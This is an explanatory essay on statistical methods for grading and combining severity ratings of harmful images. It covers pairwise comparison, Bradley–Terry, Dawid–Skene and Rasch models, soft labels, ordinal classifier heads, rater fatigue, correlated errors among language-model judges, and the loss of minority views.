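In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two images and picks the more harmful one. Because raters don't assign severity levels, this task should raise agreement most when they would rank the images in the same order but set different cutoffs between levels.

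Researchers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If image *i* has score zᵢ and image *j* has score zⱼ, the probability that a rater picks *i* as worse is

P(*i* is worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(zᵢ − zⱼ))

When two images have equal scores, each is picked as more harmful 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, the worse image is picked 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Software finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Two images don't have to be compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. In SafeAtlas-VL's test with human annotators, items from adjacent levels were about one unit apart on this scale.

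Best-worst scaling gets more information from each screen. The rater sees, say, four images and picks the most and the least harmful. These two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the middle two images unordered. A simple score for each image is the number of times raters picked it as most harmful minus the number of times they picked it as least harmful, all divided by the number of times it appeared. However, raters have to keep four disturbing pictures in mind at once.

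In a companion paper also called *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six specialists sort 34 retinal photographs into the three tiers and also compare them in pairs. The tier labels had an average weighted kappa of 0.27, while the rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.84.

Some of that large difference comes from the statistics used. Where people draw the lines between tiers affects kappa but not a correlation between rankings, so two doctors who order all the images identically could have a correlation of 1 and a poor kappa. A fairer comparison would also correlate the orders implied by each doctor's tier labels. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues did something similar for the group as a whole, and found that ranking the images by their average tier gave nearly the same order as the comparisons, with a correlation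 of 0.92. A team that only needs a ranking might therefore get most of the benefit by averaging ordinary grades from several people. This takes far fewer judgements than comparing every possible pair, which for 34 images requires 561 per person.

The main example for violence in images is *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images* (Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo, 2017), which ranked 11,659 protest photographs by how violent they looked. The researchers put each image in ten random pairs, making 58,295 pairs in total, and ten crowd workers chose the more violent-looking image in each pair. This produced almost 583,000 choices, or 50 per image. When the researchers randomly split the workers into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at 0.716. By the Spearman–Brown formula, scores from all the workers together would have a reliability of about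 0.83.

To save money, Won and colleagues had workers rate the emotions in the photographs one image at a time. The correlations between groups were lower than for violence on anger (0.568), fear (0.417) and sadness (0.362), and they suspect that single ratings were less consistent because workers had no reference scale. But the correlation for happiness was 0.875, higher than for violence. Some qualities are easier to see than others, so these results don't isolate the effect of the rating method. Having the same workers also grade violence one image at a time would have isolated it.

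The evidence from text is more favourable to comparison tasks. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which scores from comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. It also notes that studies of comparisons often include no direct ratings as a baseline.

Comparisons work less well when two images are harmful in different ways. Raters who are asked whether a bloody photograph is worse than a racist cartoon have to weigh one kind of harm against another, and their values may differ. Ranking images only within a single category of harm avoids most of this problem.

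### From a ranking to tiers

Bradley–Terry scores don't show where "moderate" begins, because the model uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities the same. A collection of holiday snapshots and a collection of battlefield photographs could each have scores from −3 to 3.

People can rank images in nearly the same order years apart while the thresholds between their grades shift. In another *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* paper, Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017) compared how specialists recruited in 2007 and in 2016 had graded the same 34 photographs. The order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94, but 30 of the 34 images had a higher average grade in 2016. A baby whose eyes looked the same could have received a more serious diagnosis. If moderators' thresholds drifted in this way, more pictures would qualify for removal,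 and comparing rankings would not reveal the change.

Somebody therefore has to choose the boundaries. A panel could look through the ranked images and pick the mildest one it considers minor, the mildest moderate one and the mildest severe one. Raters could then place each new image in one of four tiers with two comparisons, first against the boundary image for moderate and then, depending on the result, against the one for minor or severe. This amounts to grading with reference images, except that raters have to make the comparison explicitly instead of glancing at an example in the guidelines.

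This replaces each rater's own boundary with a shared one, but the labels of images close to it remain uncertain. If an image's true score is 0.1 above the boundary and the standard error of its estimated score is 0.3, a repeat of the study would put it below the boundary about 37% of the time.

### Tired and distressed raters

More careful procedures usually require people to view each image more often. In Won and colleagues' study, each protest photograph appeared in 100 individual comparisons, whereas ten people grading it separately would have seen it ten times in total. The extra viewing matters little for pictures of placards, but it is a serious burden on annotators when the pictures show torture or abuse.

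Lapses of attention and mental overload can also lower the quality of labels. The researchers in the study of unstated premises blamed these when one annotator became less consistent towards the end of each set, and they replaced that person before the final round. The inconsistency depended on an item's position in the set, which suggested that it was not a difference of opinion. The researchers could detect this pattern only because they knew the order in which the annotator had seen the items.

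Comparisons can be tiring even without graphic material. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) describes studies in which judges compared local areas by how common abuse was. The judges reported fatigue and found it hard to keep choosing between two areas that both had low levels of abuse, so the researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. Random pairs from a typical image collection would cause the same problem, because both pictures would usually be harmless. Letting raters answer "about the same" and selecting more pairs near the boundaries between severity levels would avoid many of these choices.

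Distress could shift grades in either direction. After seeing fifty injuries, one rater may find the next one ordinary and grade it as minor, while another rater may become more sensitive and grade it as severe. None of these studies measured this effect. A team could test for it by showing the same few images early in some raters' shifts and late in others', then comparing the average grades.

Measures that protect raters can also affect the labels. Blurring or removing colour makes a picture easier to look at but can hide the blood or bruising that separates two tiers. Letting people opt out is right, but the raters who remain may be harder to shock, as was probably the case with DIVE's recruitment. A senior rater who adjudicates only disputed images sees few of the harmless ones that give other raters a break. Rotating the role would spread the exposure to harmful images, though each new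 adjudicator would apply a slightly different threshold.

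## Statistical models that combine disagreeing ratings

Most datasets publish one tier per image, so someone has to combine the grades when raters disagree. If two raters choose minor and a third chooses severe, a majority vote gives minor, and so does the median, which is the middle grade in order of severity. If the tiers are numbered from 0 for none to 3 for severe, the mean is (1 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.67, which rounds to moderate, a tier that no rater chose.

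A majority vote ignores the order of the tiers. If five people choose none, none, minor, moderate and severe, the most common grade is none, even though three of the five saw some harm. The median is minor, which seems a fairer summary, but it would stay the same if the fourth person had chosen severe instead of moderate. The mean would rise, but averaging requires treating the tiers as evenly spaced, and one careless click on "severe" can shift the result.

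All three methods also give every rater equal weight, even if one is lenient and another is careless. Statistical models can estimate such differences from the grades themselves, so a team can allow for them.

### Estimating each rater's errors

The best-known of these models comes from Dawid and Skene. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from the recorded ones. The model assumes that every image has one true tier and that each rater's pattern of errors is stable. A confusion matrix describes this pattern by giving, for each true tier, the share of images that the rater puts in each tier.

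Nobody knows the true tiers or the confusion matrices in advance, so the method estimates each from the other. *DAiSEE* (2016) used it to label short videos for how bored or engaged the people in them looked, on a four-level scale. For harm grades, the steps would be:

1. Take the majority vote as the provisional tier of each image.
2. Compare each rater's grades with the provisional tiers. If a rater graded 40 provisionally moderate images and called 20 of them minor, her rate for that error is 50%.
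3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each tier is for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The third step multiplies probabilities:

P(tier *t*, given the grades) ∝ πₜ × P(first rater's grade, given *t*) × P(second rater's grade, given *t*) × …

Here πₜ is the share of all images in tier *t*. Suppose an image is either minor or moderate, and the two tiers are equally common. Two lenient raters call it minor. Each says minor for 90% of minor images but also for 50% of moderate ones. A third rater calls it moderate, as she does with 90% of moderate images and 10% of minor ones.

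| Grade | Probability if the image is minor | Probability if it is moderate |
|---|---|---|
| First lenient rater: minor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second lenient rater: minor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third rater: moderate | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All three grades | 0.081 | 0.225 |

The probability that the image is moderate is 0.225 / (0.081 + 0.225), or about 74%, although the majority vote is minor. The two minor votes are weak evidence because these raters call half of all moderate images minor. The result also depends on how common each tier is. If 80% of the images were minor and 20% moderate, the probability of moderate would fall to 41%.

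Multiplying the rates is valid only if raters make their errors independently and an image affects their answers only through its true tier. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out both assumptions. The second is doubtful for severity because it implies that an image barely in the moderate tier is as easy to grade as one in the middle of it. In practice, raters split most often near the boundary between tiers, so they tend to make mistakes on the same images, and the model becomes too confident about those images.

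Dawid–Skene also needs a lot of data. With four tiers, each rater's confusion matrix has 16 cells, 12 of which the model must estimate separately. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the number of ratings needed grows at least in proportion to the number of raters times the square of the number of tiers. DIVE's crowd raters judged about 50 images each on a five-point scale, or two per cell of a 25-cell matrix. Rare tiers make this worse. In DAiSEE, only 61 of 9,068 videos ended up with the label "very low" for engagement, so most raters can have seen few of them. A typical rater will likewise see few severe images in a mostly harmless collection. The models in *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) reduce the problem by letting raters share part of their error pattern.

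Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested how well scores from five AI judges can be combined when samples are small. The judges rated text for quality, not harm. With 1,600 news summaries, Dawid–Skene's combined scores correlated at 0.555 with human scores, compared with 0.521 for a plain mean. With 50 summaries, that advantage almost disappeared (0.529 compared with 0.526). When Ahn repeated the 50-item test with 30 random panels of five judges, Dawid–Skene did worse on average than the plain mean on all three datasets tested.

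### Separating strict raters from harmful images

The many-facet Rasch model describes each rater with a single number for how lenient they are. It estimates that number together with the severity of every image and the cut points between tiers:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = s − l − cₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses tier *k*, *s* is the image's severity, *l* is the rater's leniency, and cₖ is the cut point between tier *k* − 1 and tier *k*. Software finds the values that best fit all the grades at once.

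For example, an image might have a severity of 0.5, with a cut point of 0 between minor and moderate. If a rater of average leniency (*l* = 0) chooses one of these two tiers, she chooses moderate 62% of the time. The figure is 38% for a lenient rater (*l* = 1) and 82% for a strict one (*l* = −1).

Suppose two lenient raters grade one image moderate and two strict raters grade another moderate. The images have the same mean rating, but the Rasch model gives the first a higher severity because it takes more harm to make lenient raters choose moderate. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the model over averaging for this reason. It also notes that the cut points may be unevenly spaced, and that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced can reverse comparisons no matter how much data there is.

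The raters' workloads have to overlap for this to work. If two teams have no images in common, the model can't distinguish a strict team from one that received more harmful pictures. Researchers should also check how well the model fits. The checks in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) include how far the predicted ratings are from the real ones, whether the differences between items are large compared with the measurement error, and whether raters use every step of the scale.

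The ratings in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) suit a Rasch model, though they are of text prompts rather than images. Four people with experience of disability rated 175 prompts for harm from 1 to 5. The raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the 12 categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. They seem to have agreed about which categories were worse but used different parts of the scale, a difference that a leniency term could correct for.

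The 0.99 describes category averages, which hide disagreements about single prompts. On single prompts, alpha was 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for three separate questions about severity. Correcting for leniency would remove some of that disagreement, but Kim and colleagues don't report how much. They also found that raters gave their highest scores to categories that matched their own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings, but if it is right, one leniency number per person can't fully account for the differences between raters.

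The basic Rasch model also assumes that every rater's grades follow the images' severity equally closely. AGORA instead estimates how sensitive each judge is to real differences between items and gives each judge its own cut points, which takes four numbers per judge on a four-tier scale. With 50 news summaries, AGORA's scores had a correlation of 0.550 with human scores, compared with 0.526 for the mean. The gain was larger when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much more than others did. A team can measure how well each rater agrees with the rest before it collects any trusted labels, and if the raters all agree about equally well, it loses little by taking the mean.

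### Language models that agree with one another

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used Rasch models to compare how nine language models and people rated social media comments. The human ratings came from a collection of 50,070 comments with ten questions about each, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Seventy of the comments have more than 200 human ratings each.

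On those 70 comments, the language models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions. For the question of whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the people. But the models also matched people least on this question, with an average weighted kappa of 0.70 between a model and the median human answer.

High agreement doesn't mean the models are more accurate, because they could all share a bias and make the same mistakes. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models tended to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appeared near the name of a targeted group, and they suspect that safety training is the cause. The human median isn't the truth either, so the lower kappa doesn't prove that the models were wrong. People from many backgrounds would probably disagree more than nine models with similar training.

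The Rasch analysis also shows that all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person did. (The paper calls the rater's number "severity", but a higher value means that the rater flags less.) Relative to their general strictness, the models were especially likely to label comments hate speech but mostly less likely to label them dehumanising, violent or genocidal. About 88% of both people and models rated one comment about disabled people as calling for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models rated it as calling for genocide. Correcting each model for its general strictness would not remove these differences.

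The models' strictness also changed with the wording of the task and the subject of the comment. Four of the nine models flagged significantly fewer comments when the questions came in reverse order. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from their general strictness.

On the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, some of the models' cut points were in the wrong order. Suppose the same happened with harm tiers, so that the cut point between minor and moderate was at 1 and the one between moderate and severe was at 0. As images got worse, the most likely grade would then go straight from minor to severe, without ever being moderate. The usual remedy is to merge the tier with a neighbour. Agreement can be fairly high despite this fault, as it was on the violence question, where the models' alpha was 0.76.

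### Keeping the spread of grades

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each tier instead of combining the grades into one. If six of ten people call an image minor and four call it moderate, its soft label is 60% minor and 40% moderate. This preserves differences that averaging removes, such as the difference between an image that everyone calls moderate and one that half the raters call minor and half call severe.

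A model that learns from soft labels should predict the whole distribution, so accuracy is no longer a sufficient score. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the share of people who chose tier *k* and qₖ is the probability that the model gives it. A perfect prediction scores 0. For the 60/40 image, a model that predicts 95% minor and 5% moderate scores 0.56. Both predictions have minor as the most likely tier, so accuracy can't tell them apart.

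*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) tested soft labels on 1,103 photographs of ordinary objects, each with about 50 human labels. One set of classifiers was trained on the full distributions of labels and another on majority labels. Both were about 78% accurate, but the average KL divergence was 0.41 with soft labels and 0.60 with majority labels. The soft-label classifiers' uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely. The result makes it plausible that soft labels would help a safety model recognise disputed images, although the photographs were unrelated to harm and the object categories, unlike severity levels, have no order.

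KL divergence ignores the order of the tiers. Suppose two models both predict 60% minor and 20% moderate for the 60/40 image, but one puts the remaining 20% on none and the other puts it on severe. Both predictions have a KL divergence of 0.28. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The first prediction has a distance of 0.4, because 20% has to move two tiers, from none to moderate. The second has a distance of 0.2, because 20% has to move one tier, from severe to moderate.

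*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales in a competition on predicting human disagreement about text. Earlier rounds had used cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped because it can behave counterintuitively. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term for how much people disagreed, so even a perfect prediction scores above 0 on a disputed image. A perfect prediction for the 60/40 image scores 0.67, which is worse than the 0.51 for a model that gives only 60% to the right tier of an image on which everyone agreed.

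Soft labels need many raters. With five raters, a 60/40 split has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and with 100 raters the standard error is still 5 points. Even in a large panel, the split depends on the mix of people.

### Training a model on ordered tiers

An ordinary classifier treats severity tiers as unrelated names. SafeAtlas Guard, which Wang and colleagues trained on SafeAtlas-VL, has an extra component called a cumulative ordinal head, which uses the order of the levels. The main network processes the image, along with the request and reply if there are any, and the head reduces the result to one risk value, *r*. The head also learns four cut points, β₁ to β₄, between the dataset's five levels. The probability that an item is above level *k* is

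P(level > k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − βₖ))

Suppose the cut points are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and an image has a risk value of 2. The probabilities of being above each cut point are 99%, 95%, 73% and 27%. Their differences give the probabilities of the five levels: 1%, 4%, 22%, 46% and 27%. The image gets the fourth level, the most probable one. The head also converts the average level into a risk score from 0 to 100, which is 74 here. An error of several levels raises the training loss more than an error of one, because it puts the image on the wrong side of more cut points.

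Wang and colleagues also softened the training labels by spreading each one across the levels. For example, an item with the middle label counts as about 53% middle level, 22% each neighbouring level and 1.5% each extreme. Every item with the same label gets the same spread, whether or not anyone disagreed about it, so these aren't soft labels in the usual sense.

The largest version of SafeAtlas Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, chose the exact level for 71.5% of 5,000 test items and was within one level for 96.6%. Always choosing the middle level would be within one level for 60% of these items. The correct answers came from the same automated labelling process as the training data, so Wang and colleagues also had five people grade 600 other items and used their most common answer as the correct one.

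| Labels compared with the human grades | Exact match | Within one level | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original automated labels | 52.5% | 83.8% | 0.73 |
| SafeAtlas Guard | 59.8% | 91.7% | 0.81 |

The trained model matched people better than the automated labels did, even though it had learned from labels of that kind. This may be because training on a very large dataset can average out random labelling errors, though not consistent ones.

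Both tests combine images, requests and replies. On a safe/unsafe version of the first test, the model's F1 was 73.5 for images, 95.4 for requests and 93.2 for replies. The combined figures therefore probably overstate how well it grades images alone.

The ordinal head contributed little. Wang and colleagues compared several training methods by average F1 on 11 other safe/unsafe tests, some of them text-only. Training on just the two extreme levels gave about 68, and training on all five gave about 78. The finer scale may not explain the whole gap, because the two-level version also left out all the disputed examples. The ordinal head without softening scored between 79.8 and 80.9, depending on model size, while a simpler method that calculated a risk score from the five-level model's label probabilities scored between 79.6 and 80.9. Adding softening to the ordinal head raised its score by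 less than a point.

The risk scores still need a cut-off before anyone can use them to block images. The best cut-off was 20 for LlavaGuard's test images and 65 for a set of texts from OpenAI, so a score of 40 would count as unsafe on the first and safe on the second.

### Shared mistakes and minority views

None of these models can find the true severity of an image from the grades alone. If most raters make the same mistake, Dawid–Skene will treat the wrong tier as the true one and count the raters who were right as wrong. If every rater becomes stricter by the same amount, a Rasch model will fit the new grades just as well by raising its severity estimates for all the images.

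A simple formula estimates how much information a panel loses to shared errors. If the errors of *n* raters have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of text replies from a safety dataset. It was 0.60, so the three judges were worth about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% that they averaged individually.

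Dawid–Skene can't be relied on to fix this, because it assumes that errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it on nine language models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Dawid–Skene got 70.7% right, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On a related task, it did slightly better than the vote, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Even when all nine models agreed on the first task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Human labels aren't fully independent either, and Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth four to six independent ones.

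Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human labels, instead of the models' own votes, to start Dawid–Skene for two language models that classified how programmers had used AI. With only two raters, trusted labels are essential because a disagreement doesn't show which rater is wrong. For harm, these labels only establish the standard of whoever wrote and applied the policy.

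The models also treat minority views as rater error. For the DIVE image that only the Black raters called safe, Dawid–Skene would almost certainly label the image unsafe and count their answers as errors. AGORA gives little weight to any judge whose scores don't follow the rest of the panel. Ahn tested this by adding judges that answered at random, but a person who consistently notices a different kind of harm could be given little weight too.

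A Rasch model would treat the higher average scores of DIVE's Black raters as strictness and adjust for it. That makes sense if the label should show how an average rater would apply a policy, but not if the researchers want to measure the group's view. Wang and colleagues suggest in *Just a Strange Pic* that groups differ in how sensitive they expect other people to be, so a rater's apparent strictness may also depend on whose reaction she has in mind.

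Having one more person settle disagreements can also remove minority views. In *DisaBench*, two raters judged each of 525 AI replies, and a fifth person settled the 143 disputes. That person had experience of AI safety testing but not of disability, and called 57 of the disputed replies harmful. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters with relevant experience. The totals are only weak evidence of this, because the fifth person called 40% of the disputed replies harmful, compared with 50% of the original raters' judgments on those replies. But a model trained on the final labels could not learn from the judgments that were overruled.

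### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how many images each rater grades and on what the label should record.

| Method | Numbers to estimate per rater, with four tiers | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or median | none | a few similarly trained raters who apply one policy |
| Mean | none | rankings of images, when the raters are about equally strict |
| Many-facet Rasch model | 1 | raters who grade different but overlapping sets of images and differ mainly in strictness |
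| AGORA | 4 | raters who also differ in how closely their grades follow severity |
| Dawid–Skene | 12 | a small team in which each person grades hundreds of images or more and tends to confuse particular tiers |
| Soft label | none | many raters per image, when the label should record a range of opinion |

Soft labels are the natural choice for a dataset like DIVE, which has about 32 raters per image but only 50 images per rater, perhaps with a Rasch model to check whether some raters are stricter than others. Two annotators who grade the same few hundred images have too little data for most of these models, and a third person's independent grades would help more.

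A team that is unsure which method to use can apply two or three to the same grades. The choice hardly matters for an image that gets the same tier from all of them, but somebody should look again at any image that doesn't. For example, the majority vote and Dawid–Skene give different tiers to the image that two lenient raters called minor.
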